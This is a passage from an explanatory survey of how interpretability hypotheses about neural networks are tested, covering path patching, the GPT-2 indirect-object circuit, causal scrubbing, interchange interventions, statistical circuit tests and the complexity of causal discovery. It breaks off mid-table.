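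*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to hypotheses about any set of paths. The paper tested a standard explanation of induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern it has already seen, such as predicting "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". The explanation is that an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head finds a token marked with the current one and copies it. In a small two-layer model, the researchers fed text from another document into every path that the explanation leaves out. The explanation scored 28.2%, on a scale where 0% means it does no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing.

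They then noticed that some first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token, so these heads pass along information about it by a second route. Adding such routes to the hypothesis raised its score to 48.6%. The original hypothesis was incomplete rather than wrong, leaving out more than half of what the heads were doing. Looking at which tokens the heads attend to had not shown how much was missing.

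### A worked case: the indirect-object circuit

The best-known use of these tests is on the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. The circuit performs indirect-object identification (IOI), which means working out who receives something. If a sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all of them.

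The researchers proposed that the model finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. They worked backward from the output, using path patching to find the heads that affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Heads | Proposed job | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers (3) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output | Patching their path to the logits lowered the logit difference. Given a name, their weights ranked it among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head |
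| Negative name movers (2) | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | Patching their path to the logits raised the logit difference |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Turn the name movers away from "John" | Patching their path to the name movers' queries shifted attention toward the first "John" |
| Duplicate token heads (3) | Signal that "John" has occurred before | Patching their path to the S-inhibition heads. Two of the three attended strongly to repeats in random text |
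| Induction heads (4) | Give the same signal by another route | Patching their path to the S-inhibition heads. Two of the four showed the induction pattern in random text |
| Previous token heads (2) | Pass information about "John" to the next token, for the induction heads | Patching their path to the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers (8) | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing | Path patching again after removing the name movers |

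The most convincing test examined what the S-inhibition heads pass on. Wang and colleagues suspected two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position where that name first appeared. They wrote sentences that changed one or both signals, then copied the S-inhibition heads' activations on those sentences into runs on normal sentences. The usual logit difference was 3.55. A random name signal lowered it to 2.45, while a reversed position signal lowered it to −0.99, so that the model favored "John". Reversing both signals lowered it to −3.16. Damage alone would probably have moved the difference toward zero, but the model favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one, as the hypothesis predicts.

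To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers mean-ablated every attention head outside it. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Averages over normal IOI sentences would have kept the fact that some name occurs twice, which is exactly what the circuit is supposed to detect. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the full model and C for the circuit. They then applied three criteria:

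- **Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit alone performs like the model. F(M) was 3.56 and F(C) was 3.10, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness** asks whether they still perform alike after the same heads K are removed from both, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09.
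- **Minimality** asks whether every head in the circuit matters, at least once some others are gone. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, removing head 8.10 (layer 8, head 10) lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. The weakest backup heads changed it by only 0.04, about 1% of the original.

Circuits need to be complete as well as faithful because models can contain OR gates. If a model has two parallel copies of a mechanism, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful. But removing that copy from both the circuit and the model disables the circuit, while the model still works using the other copy. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a naive circuit of 13 heads that had no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than that of their published 26-head circuit, so it would have been preferred on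 faithfulness alone. The naive circuit failed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but the worst-case search found sets whose removal left similarly large gaps between each circuit and the model, so the published circuit is incomplete too.

The 87% is also limited in scope because the researchers left all the MLPs running. With every MLP after the first layer removed, the model couldn't do the task at all. The result therefore supports a claim about which attention heads move the names around, but provides little evidence about the other units.

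Another test changed only the prompt. If the model works by ruling out repeated names, it should do worse when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the share of cases in which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding the same sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the hypothesis could easily have failed it.

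### How the verdict depends on the method

Zhang and Nanda repeated part of this search with different settings. They changed the second "John", patched one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Every head they detected was in the published circuit, but no setting detected more than one of the three name movers. When they instead changed "Mary" and the first "John", almost every method detected all three. The results differed because changing the second "John" mostly traces how the model works out which name to avoid, while changing the other two names traces where it handles the names themselves.

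The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Some earlier work added random noise to the numbers that represent the key words, instead of replacing the words. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, this produced a clear peak around layer 16, which suggested that the model recalls facts there. The peak was two to five times as high as with word replacement, which showed no clear peak at layer 16.

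In the IOI task, noise also made one of the duplicate token heads look harmful, although it normally helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network in states it never learned to handle. The name movers normally give "Mary" 58% of their attention, but under noise they give 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the logit difference back to 1.04 times its clean value under word replacement, but only to 0.49 times under noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words whenever a suitable replacement exists.

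The readout can hide a part's effect entirely. If the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" is already about 0.0005, so a head that works against "Mary" can hardly lower it further. Neither negative name mover showed up in the probability, but both showed up in the logit difference, which can keep falling. Probability also distorts the sizes of effects, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, as Heimersheim and Nanda note.

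They trust the logit difference most, but it can also mislead. A corrupted run usually favors the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the network may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately would show this.

Even the faithfulness of a fixed circuit changes with the test. Miller and colleagues retested the published IOI circuit and found that its score changed with several choices:

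- **What to ablate.** The circuit is a claim about connections, but the original test ablated whole heads. Ablating the connections outside the circuit instead gave substantially higher scores. With the circuit's own token positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%.
- **What to replace it with.** Resampling gave lower scores than averages.
- **Where in the sentence.** The original test let each head work only at the positions where the circuit needs it. Ignoring positions, and leaving the circuit's parts intact throughout the sentence, also lowered the score.
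- **How to average.** The original 87% compares the average logit difference of the circuit with that of the model. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher figures.

The last of these is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. But if each sentence is scored separately, the circuit gets 75% on the first and 200% on the second, an average of 137.5%. Scores for individual sentences in the real data varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on many of the sentences.

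A score over 100% is also a failure, because it means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the model does. Some combinations of settings even gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a single best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. They recommend zero ablation if the task includes working out that the next word should be a name, and mean ablation if it only includes choosing the name. That seems right, and it means a figure like 87% is useful mainly for comparing circuits under identical settings, whereas the seven earlier studies they reviewed had each used a different combination.

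### Current practice

Researchers have not settled on one method since then. Heimersheim and Nanda advised using patching instead of ablation in most situations. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with patching, and that the resulting circuits were less complete and unsatisfying to examine. The paper uses mean ablation instead. This only partly contradicts the earlier advice. Patching between two prompts that differ only slightly helps to locate a part, but it leaves everything the prompts share in place, so it is a lenient test of whether a circuit can do the whole task.

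*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses mean ablation, with a score that resembles the patching formula:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Its measure of completeness, simpler than the one in the IOI work, is whether ablating the circuit itself lowers performance as much as ablating everything. This takes one test instead of a search through subsets, but it could miss the gaps that Wang's team found only by searching.

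The choice of zero point needs care. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same formula to test a circuit of MLP neurons. Its "everything ablated" run also removes the attention heads, while the circuit run leaves them and the early layers intact. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above zero, and some of the score may come from the attention heads and early layers, which were not being tested.

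Some researchers now repeat their tests with a second kind of ablation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) replaced activations with averages, then repeated the test with zeros, and found that faithfulness varied more with zeros. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried four replacement values when searching the IOI circuit for the backup heads, which stay mostly inactive until the name movers are removed. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an accuracy score of 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with averages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

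Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation on five models and six tasks, and reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. Removing a task's circuit of heads and MLPs usually hurt performance more than removing a random set of the same size, so the circuit was necessary by the usual standard. But for circuits found with one of their two search methods, removing another task's circuit hurt almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points. The model seems to need many of these parts for almost any task. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points. A claim that a part is responsible for one behavior therefore needs to be tested on other behaviors too.

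The result of a test can also depend on whether it keeps whole parts or only selected connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five models of different sizes. Most studies keep all the outgoing connections of every part in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Keeping only the selected connections lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

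## How can a whole explanation of a network's behavior be tested at once?

Replacing the output of every head outside the indirect-object circuit with its average showed that the remaining 26 heads could nearly do the task alone. This result didn't test the account of what those heads compute, because any other account of the same heads would have scored the same 87%. Wang and colleagues tested that account piece by piece, with separate experiments for the different classes of heads. Researchers have to design each experiment, and the account as a whole may still fail even if every piece passes its own test.

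Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by making every activation swap that should be harmless if the explanation is correct, all in the same run, and measuring how much of the network's performance remains. Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues introduced the method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

### An explanation as a list of permitted swaps

To use the method, a researcher has to write the explanation in a fixed format:

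- a graph of the network, whose nodes are computations (a head, a layer, or several grouped together) and whose arrows show which results each node uses
- a smaller graph, the interpretation, whose nodes compute things a person can understand
- a correspondence, which matches each node of the interpretation with a node of the network

If a node of the network has no match in the interpretation, the hypothesis is that the node doesn't matter for the behavior. For matched nodes, the researcher claims only that whenever two inputs give the same value at a node of the interpretation, the matching activations are interchangeable. The researcher doesn't have to specify how the network encodes anything.

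Chan's team gives the example of a network that takes three numbers and outputs True or False. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D outputs True if either check succeeds. A fourth part, C, also feeds into D, but under the hypothesis, both C and the third number are irrelevant.

This permits two kinds of swap. First, activations that mean the same thing under the hypothesis can replace each other. For example, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so A should give an equivalent result on both, and a researcher can copy A's activation from one run into the other. Second, anything irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from any input. This includes C's activation, and the second and third numbers where they feed into A.

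The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can in every run. It starts at the output and works backward. At each node that matters, it draws a random input that gives the same value in the interpretation, then repeats the procedure for the nodes that feed into that one, until it reaches the numbers themselves. Suppose a run starts from (5, 6, 7), for which the correct answer is True:

| Node | What has to match | Random draw | What the node runs on |
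|---|---|---|---|
| D | At least one check succeeds | (8, 0, 4) | The results of A, B and C below |
| A | First number above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (4, 1, 9) | The 4, with the other two numbers from (2, 9, 1) |
| B | Second number not above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (7, 3, 5) | The 3, with the other two numbers from (1, 8, 0) |
| C | Nothing | (0, 2, 1) | All three numbers from that draw |

So A runs on (4, 9, 1), B on (1, 3, 0) and C on (0, 2, 1). If the hypothesis is right, A's check succeeds, B's fails, and D still outputs True, even though nothing computed from (5, 6, 7) is left.

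Averaging over many such runs gives the scrubbed loss, where "loss" is a measure of error. The score compares it with the network's normal loss and with the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers among the inputs:

share recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss)

At 100%, the swaps did no damage on average. At 0%, the network's answers were no better than if somebody had shuffled them.

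If the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the network always answers correctly, and the loss is the share of wrong answers, then the correct hypothesis scores 100%. If a researcher gets one detail wrong and thinks A checks whether the first number is above 5, both checks should fail on (5, 2, 7). The test can then take D's activation from (1, 0, 4), where the network answers False, although the correct answer for (5, 2, 7) is True. Errors like this raise the loss from 0 to 0.107. The shuffled loss is 0.269, so the share recovered is (0.269 − 0.107) / 0.269, or 60%. A hypothesis that leaves out A has half the mechanism right but scores only 29%.

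A hypothesis can also score well by claiming very little. If it treats every detail of every activation as important, it permits no swaps and always gets 100%. A score therefore means little unless we know how much the hypothesis rules out.

### Parentheses and induction heads

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, so that "(())" passes and "())(" fails. The team had already worked out an explanation by other means, and divided it into three claims:

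1. Three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and closed ones. The third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero.
2. The first two heads get what they need from the first position in the string, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of open parentheses.
3. The third head depends on whether the nesting depth, counted from the right, is negative at each position.

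Claims 1 and 2 recovered 88% of the network's performance, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. The researchers expected the drop, since a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. With all three claims, a single run could combine up to 51 different inputs, 42 of them for the third head. The researchers concluded that the explanation was reasonably accurate but left out some routes or misidentified some of the features involved.

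They also tested the standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model made only of attention heads. It recovered 35%. The researchers then revised the hypothesis to let the induction head look for a match on three consecutive tokens instead of one, and to let its queries and values use what the first layer had computed about the current token. They also accounted for three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. In path-patching experiments published the following year, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found that the standard explanation left out much of what these heads do.

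### What does a score of 72% mean?

A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote in the comments that they most regretted thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. Scores around 95% would have justified calling an explanation basically correct. Given the actual scores, the author thought the explanations might be either good enough for AI safety work or nearly useless for it. The author suggested using the score to search for explanations, but judging the results by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

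Buck Shlegeris, one of the eight authors, later called the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers "by a pretty large margin". But Shlegeris thought the project's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. Shlegeris also doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and thought few others had built on the method, partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that the method had been useful on toy models, and that a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

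In a discussion under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a 2023 study by Scheurer and colleagues, one of the method's authors rejected some people's objection that the test was too strict. The reply was that scrubbing tests an especially strong prediction of the hypothesis, that all the permitted swaps together will leave average performance unchanged, and that if performance changes, it is hard to see how the hypothesis could be true. That seems right for a hypothesis that claims to be complete, though most researchers would accept a less complete one. The argument also explains how a false hypothesis can pass the test, since its prediction may still be true.

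### Errors that cancel

Scheurer and colleagues built small computations whose workings they knew, so they could check whether scrubbing gave correct results. One computation added four digits in a fixed order, and they tested 24 hypotheses about the order. Scrubbing worked well in this case. The correct hypothesis and one that only swapped the first two digits both had a loss of 0, and the loss generally rose with the number of incorrect steps in a hypothesis.

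They then found a case in which it failed. The task is XOR, in which the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The network does this badly, since it just returns the first bit. The hypothesis is wrong too, because it claims that the network returns the second bit. Scrubbing may therefore replace any input with another that has the same second bit, which makes the first bit random:

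| Input | Correct answer | Network's answer | Normal error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The swaps change the expected error on every input, but the increases and decreases cancel, so the average stays at 0.5. The hypothesis therefore passes even though it specifies the wrong bit.

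This network does no better than shuffled answers, so the share recovered is strictly 0/0. A second example avoids that problem. A computation adds up a list of numbers that ends in 1 or −1, then mistakenly adds 2, so it is always off by 2. The false hypothesis is that the computation ignores the last number. Scrubbing replaces that number at random. Half the time the error stays at 2, a quarter of the time the replacement corrects it, and a quarter of the time the error doubles to 4. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled answers, so the share recovered is 100%.

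Cancellation is more likely when a network performs poorly, because the swaps can then correct some of its errors. A related problem can affect networks that perform well. For example, the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit lower the score of the right answer. If an explanation leaves out such a part, scrubbing removes its harmful effect, which can offset performance lost elsewhere and make the explanation look complete.

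### What the data can't separate

Suppose every French email in a dataset mentions Paris, and no other email does. One researcher thinks a certain part of the network detects French, and another thinks it detects mentions of Paris. Any two emails that agree on one feature also agree on the other, so both hypotheses permit the same swaps and get the same score. If the features are only highly correlated, the wrong hypothesis may still score almost as well as the right one. Adding French emails that mention Lyon instead of Paris would help distinguish the hypotheses, but scrubbing doesn't reveal that such emails are missing.

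A very specific hypothesis can also be hard to test, because the dataset may contain no second input that matches. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. If just one text fits, the algorithm can only replace an activation with itself, so that part of the hypothesis goes untested. The method also requires exact matches, so it can't swap two activations that represent nearly the same temperature or distance.

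The level of detail also matters. A single node labeled "sorts the list" will pass whichever sorting procedure the network uses, since they all give the same results. To tell the procedures apart, the researcher has to write out the steps of the proposed one as separate nodes, which allows swaps at each step. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that two procedures that agree on all the test data can still behave very differently on other data.

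### Single inputs and an adversary

Checking the loss on each input separately reveals both cases of cancellation. In the XOR example, an error of 0 or 1 becomes 0.5 on every input. In the sum example, the expected error becomes 1 for lists that end in 1 and 3 for lists that end in −1, instead of 2 for every list. Scheurer and colleagues recommend this check, and researchers at Redwood told them that Redwood had started doing it too.

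People disagree about whether it should replace the average. If part of what a network does is effectively noise, an explanation would have to reproduce that noise on every input to pass. One of the method's developers thought this unnecessary when the aim is only to explain why the network does well on average. A commenter replied that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset may matter on another. For example, a leftover memorization circuit might do no harm in testing but ruin the answers to new questions. The commenter's argument is stronger if the aim is to predict how a network will behave on other data.

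The other remedy is to let an adversary make the hypothesis more specific, in whatever way changes the result most. A more specific hypothesis permits fewer swaps. For XOR, the adversary could add that the first bit also matters whenever the second bit is 1. Then only 00 and 10 can still replace each other. Their expected errors rise to 0.5, while 01 and 11 keep their errors of 1, so the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If only the second bit mattered, as the original hypothesis claimed, no choice among the permitted swaps could change the result. The disadvantage, as one of the study's authors noted, is that the worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

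### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should not change the network's answer. An interchange intervention can also make a swap that should change the answer, to test whether the answer changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate such a test with a tiny network that answers 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The proposed explanation is an algorithm that stores the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, then combines them. If the algorithm runs on (0, 1) but V₁ is set to the value it has on (1, 1), the answer changes from 0 to 1. To test the network in the same way, a researcher runs it on (0, 1), sets the hidden unit thought to hold V₁ to its value on (1, 1), and checks whether the network's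 answer also becomes 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

The network has two hidden units:

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers 1 if H₁ + H₂ is above 1.8. With H₁ taken from (1, 1) and H₂ from (0, 1), the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers 0 where the algorithm answers 1. This is the only disagreement among the 16 possible pairs of inputs, so the accuracy is 94%. That score needs to be compared with a baseline. A network that always answered 0 would get 75%, because the algorithm's answer is usually 0.

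The network does implement the algorithm, so the test on single units gave the wrong result. The two units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit contains a mixture of both. If the researcher rotates the pair back, swaps the first number and then restores the rotation, the network matches the algorithm in all 16 cases.

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. It rotates a layer's activations, swaps some of the rotated dimensions, rotates the result back, and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's. It then adjusts the rotation to improve the agreement, using gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains networks. This replaces a brute-force search through different groups of units.

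Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on two tasks. In one, a network received two pairs of items and had to answer yes if the items matched in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The search found separate representations of "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", which could not be broken down into representations of the individual items. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word. For example, a sentence about a mammal may follow from one about a dog. The search found a variable that seemed to represent the relation between the two words, but closer examination showed that it held the identities of the two words side by side, not their relation. Replacing both words also changes the relation, so the perfect score could not distinguish between these two possibilities.

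The false XOR hypothesis fails an interchange test. If we set the network's one stored bit to its value on another input, the network returns that other input's first bit, while the hypothesized algorithm returns the second bit. The two agree only half the time. Interchange accuracy also counts agreement input by input, so errors on different inputs can't cancel out.

Causal scrubbing is also more demanding because, if one part of a network feeds two later parts, it can give each of them a different replacement, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention gives both the same one. Scrubbing can therefore mix more inputs in one run and expose dependencies that interchange interventions miss. In the worst case, the computation it requires grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. Both methods compare only the final output, so they don't check whether values inside the network match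 the algorithm's.

Researchers now use interchange interventions well beyond toy networks. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits earlier work on distributed alignment search with making them practical in large language models. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures faithfulness by their accuracy. But distributed alignment search maximizes the same score researchers then use to judge its result, so it may find a direction that produces the predicted output when swapped but that the network doesn't normally use.

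### Statistical tests on six circuits

None of these scores has a passing threshold. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes what a perfect circuit would do and tests six published circuits against that standard. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, one to reverse a sequence and one to compute the proportion of x's. Researchers had found the other four in trained models: the induction circuit, the indirect-object circuit, a "greater-than" circuit that makes GPT-2 small complete a span of years with a later year, and a "docstring" circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation.

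| Test | What a perfect circuit would do | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Score above the full model about as often as below it | The two compiled circuits |
| Independence | When removed, leave a network whose scores are unrelated to the full model's | The two compiled circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Contain no connection that matters as little as one added at random | The two compiled circuits, induction, docstring |

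The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. Removing about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the greater-than circuit reduced their faithfulness only slightly. Still, the trained models' circuits were far from random. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30%.

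The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored slightly lower than the model on every input would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass, because its errors would again cancel out. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data show no clear violation, so with too little data, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real violation.

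They also found that removing each trained circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of its model. But when they replaced activations with ones from similar prompts, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This didn't happen when they replaced activations with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

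### Circuits in networks built to be explained

If ordinary networks are too tangled for their explanations to pass, another option is to train less tangled ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers did this by forcing most of a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

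The researchers gave the models 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other node at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary network with similar overall performance. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Performance dropped severely when the researchers removed the circuits and left everything else running.

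Even so, the circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing. If, according to the explanation, a neuron is above some threshold exactly when a token is a variable containing a string, then any normal value above the threshold should work equally well. The researchers tried something similar by forcing each node to take one of only two values. This often worked, but not on every task. One node in a circuit that counts brackets had three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, in a list, and in a nested list. Scrubbing would also replace the irrelevant nodes with their activations on random text, and early results suggested that this test was much harder to pass than one that replaces them with averages.

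The researchers argue that using averages does little harm. An average can be a value that a node never normally takes, but a circuit that depended on such a node should usually do worse, so its score should rarely be too high. This argument addresses the concern about strange values fairly well. It is less convincing about interference, because a constant removes the variation that other nodes normally pass on, and a circuit may work only when that variation is missing. The researchers say that full confidence will require some version of causal scrubbing.

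Some of the best evidence for the bracket circuit came from a prediction about new inputs. The circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long enough list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close one bracket where two are needed. The complete network did make this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. By putting extra open brackets in a comment before the list, the researchers could also make the complete network close two brackets where one was correct. "Causal Scrubbing" had proposed this kind of practical test, which doesn't depend on what a researcher puts in place of an ablated part.

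## How much cheaper is checking a causal hypothesis than finding it?

The OpenAI researchers had to train and search a special network to find their account of the bracket circuit, but they could test that account with a long list. How much easier testing is than finding depends on whether one counts experiments, computing time or years, and in medicine testing a hypothesis can even be harder than finding it.

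### Counting experiments

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Observational data can often show which variables are directly linked without showing which way the arrows point. For example, in the graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, A and C vary together, but not among cases with the same value of B. Of the graphs with these two links, only A → B ← C produces a different pattern. Observation therefore leaves a set of candidate graphs, and researchers need experiments to tell them apart.

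*Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya, 2022) compares two problems. In verification, an expert names one of the candidate graphs, and a researcher checks whether it is the true graph, using as few interventions as possible. In search, the researcher has to find the true graph without an expert.

Setting a variable reveals the direction of all its links, because the neighbors that respond are its effects and the others are its causes. Some other directions then follow by elimination. If the researcher learns that A → B, and B is linked to C but A is not, then the second link must be B → C, because two arrows meeting at B would have shown up in the observational data.

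Elimination can't settle every arrow. Choo and colleagues call an arrow from u to v "covered" if u and v have the same direct causes, apart from u itself:

parents(v) = parents(u) ∪ {u}

Reversing a covered arrow gives a graph that predicts exactly the same observations, so the researcher has to intervene on at least one of the two variables it connects. Choo and colleagues proved that doing this for every covered arrow is enough to establish the directions of all the other arrows too. The minimum number of single-variable interventions needed to verify a graph is therefore the size of the smallest set of variables that includes at least one end of every covered arrow. Mathematicians call such a set a minimum vertex cover, and a computer can find it quickly here because covered arrows never form loops.

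In a chain of 1,000 variables, X₁ → X₂ → … → X₁₀₀₀, only the first arrow is covered, because X₁ has no causes and X₂ has none besides X₁. The second arrow isn't covered because X₁ is a direct cause of X₂ but not of X₃, and the same reasoning applies to every later arrow. One intervention therefore verifies the whole graph. The researcher sets X₁ and sees X₂ respond, and the other 998 directions follow by elimination.

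Without the expert, the researcher knows only that the variables form a chain in which no two arrows point at the same variable. Any of the 1,000 variables could be the source from which all the arrows lead away. Setting the middle variable shows which side the source is on, and setting the middle variable of that side halves the search again. Nine interventions are always enough, since the number of possible sources falls from 1,000 to at most 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and finally 1.

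In general, for n variables, Choo and colleagues' search method needs at most on the order of log n times as many interventions as verification. The chain shows that no method can improve on that factor in every case.

The gap between checking and finding can be even smaller. If all 1,000 variables are linked to one another, checking a proposed graph takes 500 interventions, while finding the graph without an expert takes at most 999. But the gap can be much larger when only some of the links matter. *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) describes graphs in which one intervention is enough to check all the links of interest. A researcher who doesn't know the graph may have to set enough variables to include at least one end of each of those links.

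The search also has to be sequential to need so few interventions. A researcher who must choose all the interventions on the chain in advance needs 500, one for every second variable. With two rounds, 43 are enough: 22 spread evenly along the chain, then 21 in the stretch that contains the source. Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, show that in the worst case, the number of interventions needed with r rounds grows roughly as r × n^(1/r), for r up to about log n. If every experiment were a year-long trial, a researcher could finish the search in nine years with nine trials or in one year with 500.

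These results require strong assumptions. Interventions must be ideal, meaning they set a variable completely and provide unlimited data, so the researcher never misses an effect. There must also be no hidden confounders and no effects that happen to cancel exactly. Real experiments have limited data, and detecting a drop in heart attacks from 10% to 8.5% takes 5,850 people per group, so nine experiments with two groups each would take about 105,000 people. Some interventions are also harder than others. Choo and colleagues note that it is easier to change people's diets than to make them smoke.

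These counts apply only once somebody has listed the variables, which is perhaps their most important limitation. In science, thinking of the right variable is often the hard part of a discovery.

### Counting computing time

In a neural network, researchers have a complete list of parts and know the direction of every connection. They still have to find out which parts matter for a behavior, and this mainly takes computing time.

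Computer scientists consider a problem easy if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. In an NP problem, such as sudoku, a proposed solution is easy to check but may be hard to find. The hardest NP problems are called NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves them quickly in every case. In a coNP problem, a counterexample is easy to check, but there may be no quick way to confirm that none exists. A Σ₂ᵖ problem combines both difficulties, because it requires finding a proposal that has no counterexample.

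*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) applies these classes to explanations of a single decision. Suppose a network rejects a paper submitted to a journal. A "sufficient reason" is a set of features, such as having more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, that guarantees the rejection whatever the paper's other features are.

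In a one-layer network, each feature raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. To check a proposed reason, a researcher can set every other feature to whichever value most favors acceptance, then run the network once. This shortcut fails in a multilayer perceptron, a network with several layers of neurons, because the features interact. With 50 other yes-or-no features, a counterexample could be any of about 10^15 combinations. Barceló and colleagues proved that, for such networks, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete and finding a smallest one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Finding a smallest reason is therefore probably harder than checking one, although checking is also hard.

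Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, did the same for questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons:

| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
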